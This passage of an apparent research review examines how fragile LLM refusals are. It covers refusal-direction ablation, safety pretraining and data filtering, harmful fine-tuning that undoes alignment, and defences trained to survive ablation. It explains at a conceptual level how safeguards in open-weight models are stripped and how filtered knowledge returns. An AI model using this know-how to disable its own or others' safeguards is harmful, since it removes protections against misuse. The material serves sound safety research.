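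A model's written reasoning can help maintain a refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 harmful requests that R1-Distill-Llama-8B normally refused. To push the model's activations away from refusal, they subtracted the refusal direction rather than ablating it.

| Reasoning text | Activations pushed away from refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
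| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten during the push | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten during the push | No | 48% |

With its original reasoning, the model still refused most requests because that text supported refusing. When it wrote new reasoning under the intervention, the new text supported complying, and that text alone led to compliance in 48% of cases after Yang and colleagues stopped the intervention. Reasoning is therefore a second source of refusal only if the intervention does not affect it. This gives little protection against tampering, because anyone running an open-weight model can intervene while it reasons. This model learned to reason through supervised distillation, so the effect does not depend on the model itself being trained with RL.

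Ablating certain attention heads makes some reasoning models refuse more. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* trained a classifier to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse. In poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high during the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Ablating about 3% of the attention heads, chosen because they suppressed refusal, brought harmful compliance below 10%. The drop in predicted refusal was small or absent in Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which the paper classes as RL-trained, so training a model to reason with RL does not always produce this drop.

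## Models trained for safety during pretraining

Since post-training seems to build refusal on signals from pretraining, some researchers try to make a model safe before post-training begins. One approach adds pretraining text that teaches the model to recognize and decline harmful requests. Another removes text about a dangerous subject so that the model never learns enough to help with it. Ablation can disable the refusals taught by the first approach, but it cannot supply the facts withheld by the second.

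### Six versions of one small model

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of SmolLM2 1.7B, a small open-weight model, on 600 billion tokens each. They first scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). One version was trained only on text scored 0. Other versions were also trained on text scored 1 to 3, which a language model had rewritten to add context and warnings. Some of these were also trained on refusal dialogues based on text scored 4 or 5. The last addition was a harmfulness tag, a special marker placed at random points in unsafe passages.

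All versions then went through instruction tuning that included safety examples, so their refusals still came partly from post-training. After this tuning, they complied with almost no harmful requests. Differences appeared when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned them on harmless school mathematics.

*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested directional ablation on six of the versions and four other chat models: the original SmolLM2 1.7B, GLM-4 9B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each of the ten models answered 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests with and without the ablation, making 20 systems, and ChatGPT-5 judged whether each answer was a refusal. The table shows the study's ranking beside the fine-tuning results of Maini and colleagues.

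| Pretraining data | Harmful compliance after mathematics fine-tuning | Refusal of harmful requests after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | Fell |
| Safe text only | 43.8% | Fell |
| Safe and rewritten text | 33.6% | Fell a lot, from the highest starting level |
| Safe and rewritten text, refusal dialogues | 25.1% | Fell less |
| Safe and rewritten text, tags | – | Fell slightly |
| Safe and rewritten text, refusal dialogues, tags | – | Fell least |

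The richer recipes did better under both kinds of tampering. Maini and colleagues reduced harmful compliance to 20.0% by adding essays that explain why certain behavior is harmful, and to about 8% with tags. Compliance was about 30% when the tags appeared only during instruction tuning. The tags also allow a decoding method that drops continuations likely to lead to the tag, but anyone running an open-weight model can turn that method off.

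Agnihotri and colleagues think that the combined recipes spread safety cues over more of the network, so that no single direction carries them all, but they did not measure this. The versions with tags were also trained on tagged examples during instruction tuning, and the full-recipe model's published name suggests that it was tuned on a later version of the instruction data than the other five models were. Some of its advantage may therefore come from post-training.

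The paper also describes refusal-only training as the most fragile kind, but none of the six versions had refusal dialogues without rewritten text. Adding the dialogues to the rewritten text made the loss smaller, so the ranking in the table supports combining ingredients and is not evidence against refusal dialogues.

### Whether the ablation found the right direction

Fifty requests are too few to separate recipes with similar results. If a model refuses 80% of harmful requests overall, a sample of 50 will usually give a rate between 69% and 91%. The study has no error bars and only one model per recipe. Large drops, such as those in Llama 3.3 and the original SmolLM2, are probably real, but the order of the best recipes could easily change in a second test.

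ChatGPT-5 was a fairly reliable judge. Two people labeled 200 of the answers and agreed on 195, and ChatGPT-5's refusal counts had a correlation of about 0.98 with theirs, compared with about 0.75 for keyword matching. But it could only label answers as refusals or non-refusals, so incoherent answers had to get one of those labels. Agnihotri and colleagues did not measure general ability after the ablation, so it is unknown whether the ablation affected only refusal.

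A bigger problem is how they computed the direction. According to the paper, they subtracted each group's own average from its activations, pooled the harmful and harmless groups, and took the first principal component, the direction along which the pooled data vary most. This subtraction removes the difference between the groups' averages, which Arditi and colleagues used to find the refusal direction.

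Suppose two harmful requests have activations (6, 5) and (4, 5), and two harmless ones have (3, 1) and (1, 1). The group averages are (5, 5) and (2, 1), which differ by (3, 4). Subtracting each group's average from its activations leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in both groups, so the first principal component is (1, 0). Ablating this component reduces the difference between the averages to (0, 4), which is 80% of its original length.

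In most of the ten models the ablation reduced refusal, so either the direction overlapped with refusal or the code differs from the description. But a model could also seem robust because the direction missed its refusal mechanism. That is a likely explanation for Qwen3 14B, which lost no refusals. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) ablated up to ten random directions in Qwen3 8B and 14B, and refusal did not change. With the difference-in-means direction, harmful compliance rose from 2% to 51% in Qwen3 4B and from 20% to 80% in Qwen3 1.7B. Yamaguchi and colleagues also removed most refusals from Qwen3 8B, so directional ablation can reduce refusal in this family.

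The same doubt applies to the combined recipes. One group of Chang and colleagues' models also looked robust until the direction came from a different location. Agnihotri and colleagues did not check whether adding their direction to harmless requests caused refusals.

The error could be in the opposite direction for the weaker recipes. Ablating random directions raised harmful compliance in Qwen3 1.7B from 22% to 45%, so models of this size can lose refusals through general disturbance. The SmolLM2 study used an equally small model and had no random-direction control, so it can't rule this out.

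### When safety text enters pretraining

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same model design and much of the same data, but varied the timing. They trained on safe text alone at first and added the rewritten text and refusal dialogues after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, or never. With ordinary decoding, the base models that received these additions from 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one trained only on safe text was the least safe. The model that received them from 20% also did well after fine-tuning on mathematics. Starting later means less safety text in total, so the comparison does not isolate timing.

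Starting safety training earlier in pretraining made safe and harmful text easier for a simple classifier to tell apart in the final layer. This doesn't necessarily make refusal more robust, because if post-training connects refusal to one very clear signal, a single ablation may remove it more cleanly.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, controlled the amount of text by training six copies of an OLMo 2 1B checkpoint, taken after about 49 billion tokens, on 500 million more tokens each. The copies differed only in the content of those tokens, the last before instruction tuning. One copy was trained on ordinary web text, and another on safety text consisting of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. The other four were each trained on one of filtered web text, writing about norms and AI governance, mathematics, or synthetic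 educational text. All six then went through the same SFT, which included refusal examples, and the same DPO on preferences for helpful answers.

After SFT, the web copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety copy 88.2%. They also scored within about a point of each other on general ability and instruction following, so a developer would have had no reason to prefer either. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety copy. Lu and colleagues found a similar gap with RL on two arithmetic tasks, and in a second model, Pythia 1B. The table shows how far refusal of harmful requests fell, in percentage points.

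| Model and training after SFT | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B, RL on greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| OLMo 2 1B, RL on number puzzles | 18.2 | 10.5 |
| Pythia 1B, DPO | 25.3 | 10.5 |

In both RL tasks, the two copies learned the arithmetic equally well, so learning less does not explain why the safety copy kept its refusals. The Pythia result is harder to interpret because its safety copy refused less often to begin with (79.6% against 84.3%).

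The order of the text mattered as well as its content. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on both the safety text and the filtered web text, in opposite orders. DPO lowered refusal by about 21 points on average when the safety text came last and about 36 when it came first. The text on norms and governance contained more explicit refusal language but gave no consistent benefit, so learning to imitate refusals doesn't explain the protection. Synthetic educational text unrelated to safety also gave some protection.

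The effect may not matter much for models of normal size. When training started from a checkpoint at 49 billion tokens, the final window was about 1% of earlier pretraining. When Lu and colleagues started from a checkpoint at 504 billion tokens, the gap between the two copies shrank from 9.1 to 3.0 points, which is within the variation between runs. At 4 trillion tokens, the gap was about 0.5 points, and a 1% window would need 40 billion tokens of safety text. The effect that survived was a general readiness to refuse. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were.

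This experiment tested resistance to further training and did not ablate anything. Lu and colleagues measured how strongly the two copies' activations pointed along a refusal direction, but this measurement did not cleanly separate the two. DPO changed both copies' weights by almost the same amount. A single direction may not capture what protects the safety copy, and a natural next test would be to run ablations on both copies after SFT.

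### Removing dangerous knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, took the second approach and removed the knowledge itself. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. A list of key terms flagged about 8% to 9% of documents. The stronger filter removed every flagged document, while the weaker one used a classifier to restore some harmless documents in the last stage of pretraining. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

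O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions that serve as a relatively harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.6% and the weakly filtered model scored 33.9%, where guessing gives 25%. On MMLU, which tests general knowledge, they scored 45.7% and 44.7%. Counting only points above guessing, the filter removed about half of the targeted knowledge and about 5% of general knowledge.

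O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on biothreat-related papers. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it through 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier post-training safeguards had failed within several hundred steps, and often within a few dozen. The study also tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that pushes a model's activations on harmful text to be orthogonal to the original ones. Circuit breaking initially suppressed the knowledge about as well as filtering did, but ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression, while leaving the filtered models' scores unchanged.

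This contrast is good evidence that circuit breaking hides knowledge the model still has. Wikipedia text is very unlikely to have taught the model the specialist answers, so the text must have restored access to them.

When O'Brien and colleagues optimized changes to the activations in several layers, the models trained on filtered data did surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions. But the models did not improve when they had to score each answer without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the changes made the models better at guessing from the options.

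Someone can get around filtering by supplying the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on research abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking helped because it also impaired the model's use of such text, and combining it with filtering worked better than either defense alone. No combination withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied. They point out that a person who can find the right document may not need the model much, though a model could still help them understand it.

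### How much training brings the knowledge back

The figure of 300 million tokens does not apply to every filtered model. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute and trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters on web text after removing the most medical fifth. They counted how many tokens of medical papers a filtered model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The largest filtered model needed only about 0.1 million tokens.

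Model size explains little of the gap between the two studies. The 0.1 million tokens are about 0.0005% of this model's pretraining tokens, while the 300 million are about 0.05% for the models of O'Brien and colleagues. The studies differ more in what they measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by picking up their vocabulary and style, whereas answering specialist questions requires knowing particular facts. Filtering may therefore protect detailed knowledge for much longer than it protects general familiarity with a field.

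Glarou and Jaggi also tried actively suppressing medical knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. At the largest size, the fine-tuning needed rose to about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as much as with filtering alone. A standard unlearning method applied after pretraining needed only about 0.15 million. The advantage of suppression grew with model size, from about threefold at 113 million parameters. Suppression had a small effect on general text and a somewhat larger one on related knowledge, making the model worse at biology questions.

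Computing costs are unlikely to stop anyone at these scales. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studies models that predict protein sequences and were trained without viral proteins. It estimates that one full fine-tuning run to restore the missing ability costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be a bigger obstacle than computing. The question set and papers they used cost their creators more than $200,000 to put together, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect. It is unknown how much of this material an attacker would need.

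### Declining and not knowing

Suppose two models both fail to explain how to open a certain lock. The first could explain it but refuses, while the second had no text about locks in its training data. After refusal is ablated, the first model gives a correct explanation and the second gives at most a confident wrong one. Measuring refusal rates before ablation doesn't distinguish the models if both refuse, and if the second answers wrongly instead of refusing, it is scored as less safe than the first.

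*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) separates refusal from knowledge, using questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Ablating the refusal direction made the tested model less likely to refuse when it had to answer in its own words, but barely changed the probability of the correct letter on the multiple-choice version. The model already had the knowledge before the ablation, and the refusal direction only affected whether it would write an answer. This makes multiple-choice scores a poor test of refusal and refusal rates a poor test of knowledge.

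O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works against precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not against propensities such as rudeness or willingness to comply, which a model can show without any special facts. This distinction helps explain why filtering succeeded for them but backfired for Maini and colleagues, whose model trained only on safe text complied with harmful requests more often after fine-tuning than the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues tested their proposal on two of Maini and colleagues' instruction-tuned models. The one trained on filtered data was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning and much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. Circuit breaking, which had quickly failed at suppressing knowledge, was effective at keeping these models from complying.

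Both models had only 1.7 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for larger ones. The pattern does fit the evidence that post-training connects refusal to a representation of harm already present in the base model. A model trained on no harmful text may have a weaker representation of harm, and so may learn a refusal that is easier to remove. If so, neither ignorance nor a dependable refusal would stop it from complying with a harmful request that takes no special knowledge, such as writing an insulting message.

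## Undoing and restoring alignment by further fine-tuning

Ablation tests whether a behavior depends on a particular component, while further fine-tuning tests whether a network still contains a behavior that earlier training suppressed, and how much training it takes to bring it back. O'Brien and colleagues used further fine-tuning to distinguish between knowledge that circuit breaking hides and knowledge that filtering keeps out of the network.

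Networks can learn new behavior quickly, so the fast return of an old behavior does not by itself show that it was still there. The test needs a comparison model that never had the behavior. If that model learns it just as fast, the earlier training may have removed it.

### Wrappers around intact abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, made this comparison in small transformers with known abilities. In one experiment, they pretrained a model to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned it to count b. In some versions, the fine-tuning strings always contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a and adding 1. If n is the count of a, the model only had to learn

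g(n) = n + 1

on top of what it could already do. Jain and colleagues call such a small added transformation a wrapper.

Removing 5 to 15 neurons made the fine-tuned model better at counting a again and worse at counting b. A simple classifier could also read the count of a from the model's activations, although the model no longer gave that count as its answer. When trained to count a again, the model reached perfect accuracy after about 3,000 steps, while a comparison model that had started out counting b needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. Recovery took only 100 to 1,000 steps when pretraining had included more practice with b, apparently because fine-tuning then had less to change.

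The view that fine-tuning only adds a thin wrapper over existing capabilities held best at low learning rates. In a transformer compiled from a program that counts the letter "a", fine-tuning at a higher rate changed which letters the model attended to, but only when the training strings ruled out a shortcut.

Jain and colleagues also pretrained language models to write short stories with features such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned them not to write twists. The table shows the percentage of stories with a twist as the researchers trained the ability back in. The first row is for one of their three methods of removing twists.

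| Training history | 0 steps | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists, then trained not to write them | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Pretrained without twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from only 16 stories, and 56% against 31% would mean nine stories against five. The training loss is better evidence because, within 30 to 300 steps, it fell lower in the fine-tuned models than it ever did in the comparison models.

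### DPO and toxic neurons

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied preference training on natural language, in GPT-2 Medium (2019). They trained a classifier to recognize toxic text and looked for MLP neurons that write along the direction it had learned. A neuron adds

σ(k·x)v

to the residual stream x. Here k holds its incoming weights, v is the vector it writes, and σ turns negative inputs into values near zero. They identified 128 neurons whose v pointed toward toxic language.

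DPO lowered the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.453 to 0.208, but it hardly changed the toxic neurons. Instead, small adjustments to many neurons in earlier layers together shifted the residual stream, which changed the toxic neurons' input. Suppose a toxic neuron has input weights k = (2, 1) and output weights v, and the residual stream is x = (1, 2), so the neuron's input is k·x = 4. If training shifts x by (−1, −1), the input drops to 1 and the neuron contributes much less, although k and v are unchanged. Multiplying k by 4 would restore the original input.

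Lee, Bai and colleagues tested their account by strengthening the incoming weights of seven toxic neurons. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, with almost no change in perplexity. DPO had therefore made the model less likely to produce toxic text without removing its ability to do so.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) corrected part of this explanation. They repeated the DPO training on GPT-2 Medium and three newer base models, then set the toxic neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. About half of all MLP neurons had shifted in a way that reduced toxicity, and setting all of those to their new activations reproduced 85% to 121% of the effect. The result can exceed 100% because the neurons whose changes had increased toxicity were left out.

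Both results can be true. Strengthening a few neurons is enough to bring toxicity back, but quieting those neurons is only a small part of what DPO did. Finding the easiest way to undo DPO would therefore not locate most of its effect.

Both early studies concluded that training leaves old abilities in place, and later evidence mostly supports this. There is less support for the idea that training adds a thin, local wrapper. Jain and colleagues often found the wrapper in the second half of the network, whereas DPO made small changes throughout GPT-2 Medium. Lee, Bai and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from a term in DPO that penalizes departures from the original model, but they did not test this. *Represented but misread* found that SFT also reached deep into OLMo 2 7B.

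### The compression argument

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a general reason why alignment might be easy to undo. A language model can be used to compress text, with a token to which it assigns probability p taking −log₂ p bits to store. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/8 takes three, so a model that predicts a dataset well also compresses it well.

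Ji and colleagues consider a large pretraining dataset D₁, a small alignment dataset D₂ and an even smaller new dataset D₃. They prove that, under their assumptions, adding D₃ worsens compression of the first two at very different rates:

change on D₂ ≈ k × change on D₁, where k = |D₁|/|D₂|

up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, a disturbance that costs 0.001 bits per token on pretraining text costs something like 1 bit per token on alignment text. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

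They call this property elasticity and divide it into two effects. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original output distribution. Rebound is the tendency of a more deeply aligned model to return to that distribution faster when later training works against the alignment.

The proof treats the model as if it had learned from all three datasets pooled. In practice, fine-tuning comes last and usually uses only the new data, so the order of training and the learning rate also matter. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues list as its main limitation. The argument concerns only the size of each dataset, so it should apply equally to a small dataset of harmful answers.

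To test resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during SFT and collected answers from each. They trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers, then compared the losses. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.096. This is weak evidence of a pull toward the base model, because the two directions used different answers, which may not have been equally easy to predict, and neither ended at the base model itself.

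### Whether stronger alignment reverts faster

In the rebound experiments, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers began with better safety scores, but their scores dropped faster and ended up worse. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews. The initial drop was also faster in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining.

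A faster drop could reflect a higher starting point, since a model that gives more safe answers has more of them to lose. A higher starting point doesn't explain the lower final scores as easily, so they are better evidence for rebound.

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) varied how long they trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B base models on safe answers before switching to unsafe ones. The models quickly returned to their original safety level however long the safe training had lasted. This supports the weaker claim that more training of the same kind gives little protection.

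Fine-tuning can also undo misalignment. Huang, Chen and Dong trained models on data that made them broadly misaligned, then on harmless answers, and the misalignment disappeared within a few steps. So a short period of fine-tuning is easy to reverse whether it made the model safer or less safe, and language models do not resist alignment in particular.

The variety of the training data mattered more than the length of training. Among models with the same safety score, those trained on refusals with a fixed wording lost their safety fastest, even when the later training used ordinary instructions. Huang, Chen and Dong derive an expression that predicts this. In its simplest form, and apart from a scaling factor, the pull on a model's safety is

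F = −P Σ aᵢ² + (1 − P) Σ nᵢ²

P is the probability of a safe answer. At a given position, aᵢ is the probability of token i among safe answers, and nᵢ is its probability among unsafe answers. A negative F pulls the model away from safe answers. Suppose P is 0.9 and unsafe answers have four equally common openings, so Σ nᵢ² = 0.25. If all safe answers open the same way, Σ aᵢ² = 1 and F = −0.9 + 0.025 = −0.875. If they also have four equally common openings, Σ aᵢ² = 0.25 and F = −0.225 + 0.025 = −0.2. The derivation covers only SFT with limited data, and the researchers did not measure these forces directly.

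Labunets found a similar pattern with ablation, which removed fewer refusals from models trained on more varied openings. Narrow training data may therefore make refusal fragile under both tests, although the two studies used different models and varied the training data in different ways.

### What a reverted model goes back to

A chat model that loses its refusals does not necessarily revert to its base model. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 harmless examples and measured how far the fine-tuned models' outputs were from those of the base and original chat models. In the table, "large" examples have the largest gradients, so they change the model's weights the most, and "medium" examples have gradients near the median. Distances are Kullback–Leibler divergences.

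| Model | Examples | Distance from base | Distance from original chat model | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Large | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Medium | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Large | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medium | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

In both families, the examples that did more damage to safety also left the model closer to its base version. But the Llama model was still much closer to the original chat model than to the base model, even though its harmful compliance had risen from 3.2% to 15.1%. It had lost part of its safety training without generally reverting to its base version. The high-gradient examples also tended to have very short answers, so some of the movement toward the base model may reflect a change in style. The weights provide only modest evidence of reversion, because the gradients of these examples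 pointed slightly more toward the base model's weights in parts of the last layer, but not in the middle layers.

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of six chat models after fine-tuning on up to 100 harmful examples had removed nearly all their refusals. They trained a simple classifier on each original model to separate harmful from harmless prompts, then applied it to the fine-tuned version. It ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 75% to 99.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the fine-tuned models had kept much of their information about harm. This information probably came from pretraining, because three of the corresponding base models separated the prompts almost as well as their chat versions.

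Much of the refusal mechanism also survived fine-tuning. Lee, Lee and colleagues copied the original model's internal state into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time. This restored refusal when the copied layer was above a certain depth, around layer 15 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, so the later layers could still produce a refusal given the right input.

They then froze every layer up to roughly that depth and repeated the harmful fine-tuning. In Llama, refusal again fell to between 0% and 1%. Restoring it now required copying the state at layer 27 or 28, so the damage had moved to the layers that could still change. Wei and colleagues' experiment with frozen weights had a similar outcome. Freezing did preserve Llama's refusals when the fine-tuning used 10 harmful examples, but not when it used 25.

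In OLMo 2 13B, a safety classifier judged 89% to 95% of answers unsafe after ordinary harmful fine-tuning, compared with 23% to 63% when the lower layers were frozen. Refusal rates did not reflect this benefit because they stayed close to zero in both cases. Across the six models, many of the additional safe answers contained legal or ethical warnings without an explicit refusal.

Harmful fine-tuning can also alter how a model represents harm. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), it lowered the probability of opening with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07 across five models. It also rotated the harmfulness direction by an average of 54.4 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the original). Harmful and harmless prompts can remain separable after such a rotation, but a detector built for the original model may need adjusting. Lee, Lee and colleagues' classifier often ranked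 prompts well, but its original cutoff mislabeled many of them.

A reverted model also keeps a trace of its earlier alignment. Huang, Chen and Dong took models whose safety scores had fallen back to about the starting level and trained them on safe answers again. The models that had originally been trained on more safe answers relearned faster. Since their scores matched before this retraining, the difference must come from something the score did not capture. Reversal therefore does not erase alignment training or exactly restore the base model. The compression argument does not explain the faster relearning.

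### Restoring refusal after ablation

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, studied the reverse case by editing the weights of five chat models to ablate the refusal direction, then giving the models ordinary further training. One version was trained with SFT on general instructions, about 0.1% of which had refusals as answers. Another was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a learned reward model. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each version refused, and its last column is a control without ablation.

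| Model | Intact | Ablated | Ablated, then SFT | Ablated, then RLHF | Intact, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 | 99 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 | 96 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 | 98 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 | 79 |

SFT raised the ablated models' average refusal rate from 6% to 61%, still below the controls' average of 94%. RLHF left the average at 7%. The two methods used different data and settings, so these results do not show that SFT is better at restoring refusal. The SFT data included written refusals, while the RLHF data supplied only prompts. A model that refuses 1% of harmful requests rarely produces a refusal for the reward model to score highly, which may explain why RLHF had so little effect.

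Glass and colleagues then checked whether SFT had reversed the weight edit. If W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream and d is the refusal direction, full ablation replaces W with

W' = W − d(dᵀW)

The row vector dᵀW describes which inputs make the matrix W write along d. Suppose it is (3, 4) before the edit and (0, 0) after it. If fine-tuning then changes it to (−0.4, 0.3), the matrix writes along d again, but in response to different inputs. The new vector is at right angles to the old one, so none of the original pattern has returned.

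The five models showed almost exactly this. Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit, and the new pattern along d had an average cosine similarity of only 0.071 with the old one. Refusal therefore returned through a different mechanism. Glass and colleagues did not identify that mechanism, so it is unknown whether it uses existing components or new ones. They also did not ablate the recovered models again to see whether refusal still depended on the original direction.

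The edits differed between model families, which complicates the comparison. Glass and colleagues removed the direction completely in the Llama models but only reduced it in Qwen and SOLAR, by amounts that varied from layer to layer. Qwen and SOLAR recovered the most, and the remaining signal may have helped them do so.

Even so, the ablated models evidently retained information about when to refuse, since a small share of refusals in general training data restored much of the behavior. Qwen3 14B's refusal rate fell here from 99% to 12%, which adds to the doubts about its robustness in Agnihotri and colleagues' study.

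### Where the two kinds of fragility coincide and diverge

Fine-tuning and ablation can damage refusal in similar ways. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on ten harmful examples weakened the refusal-related directions in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the model complied with more harmful requests as they weakened. When refusal depends mostly on one signal, an experimenter can project that signal out, and fine-tuning can suppress it with a small change.

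Directional ablation is a change to the weights, as the equation above shows, so if it removes refusal, some small weight change is enough to do so. Ordinary fine-tuning may not find that change, since the training data determine which direction the weights move. Backup components protect against ablation more reliably than against fine-tuning. A model can keep refusing after losing any single component and still lose its refusals to fine-tuning, which can weaken several mechanisms at once or strengthen the tendency to comply.

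Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, found a case in which the refusal direction was a poor guide to safety. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B chat models on code, German summaries and science questions in turn. They also trained some versions on 500 safety examples to protect refusal, either by imitating the supplied answers or by matching the original chat model's probabilities.

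Imitation lowered Mistral's harmful compliance by an average of 51.1 percentage points from the original model's level, compared with 5.4 points for matching probabilities. But imitation moved the refusal direction further from its original position. In Llama, ablating the refusal direction computed from the fine-tuned model itself left refusal largely intact after imitation.

This apparent robustness may have come with a loss of helpfulness. Imitation raised Mistral's refusals of difficult but harmless requests by 53.4 points, while matching probabilities raised them by 5.1, and Llama showed the same contrast. A general tendency to refuse could remain after one direction is ablated, as Du and colleagues suggested for the Tülu SFT model. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also used a fixed layer and token position for each model, so ablating a direction from another layer or position might have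 removed more refusals, as it did in some of Chang and colleagues' models.

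## Defences trained to survive ablation, and tests of tamper resistance

A developer who knows that a chat model's refusals depend on one direction can train the model to refuse without it. In methods that do this, the developer estimates the model's current refusal mechanism, ablates it while the model processes harmful requests, and trains the model to refuse anyway. The ablation removes the model's activity along that direction, so training has to build up other routes to refusal. The developer can then estimate the changed mechanism and repeat the process. Training on harmless requests without ablation keeps the model from learning to refuse everything.

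These methods start from a finished chat model, so the treated and untreated versions share the same pretraining and original safety training. This allows a clean comparison between two kinds of post-training.

### Ablating one direction during training

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, first studied attacks on the prompt, comparing a model's activations on harmful requests with its activations on rewritten versions that had defeated its refusals. Across three chat models and four kinds of attack, rewriting shifted the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they reset the signal along that direction to its normal value for harmful requests, the attacks stopped working. This second result doesn't prove that the attacks worked by suppressing that signal. Adding the refusal direction makes chat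 models refuse even harmless requests, so restoring it could block an attack that had worked in some other way.

If attacks on the prompt act like ablation, training against ablation should protect against them too. Adversarial training normally solves a problem of the form

max_θ min_δ S(H + δ; θ)

averaged over harmful requests. H is the model's activations, δ is a limited change to them, θ is the model's weights, and S measures how strongly the model prefers refusing to complying. The inner search looks for the change that does the most damage, and training then adjusts the weights to withstand it. The search is expensive because it has to run again for every batch of examples. Yu and colleagues found that ablating the refusal direction comes close to the worst change, so their method, ReFAT, uses ablation instead of a search. It recomputes the direction during training from random samples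 of harmful and harmless requests.

Their ablation sets the signal to its average on harmless requests, because setting it to zero had noticeably degraded the models. In the earlier example, harmful requests measured 7 along the refusal direction and harmless ones measured 2. Ordinary directional ablation would change the 7 to 0, while this version changes it to 2.

ReFAT lowered harmful compliance under a range of prompt attacks in all three models and preserved abilities such as question answering. But it has no official implementation, and Coalson and Hong (2026) left it out of their comparison in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* because they could not reliably reproduce its results.

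If training ablates only one direction at a time, the model could move its refusals to a new direction, then move them back once training ablates the new one instead. It would then have several refusal directions but be unable to refuse when all of them are ablated.

### Ablating every direction found so far

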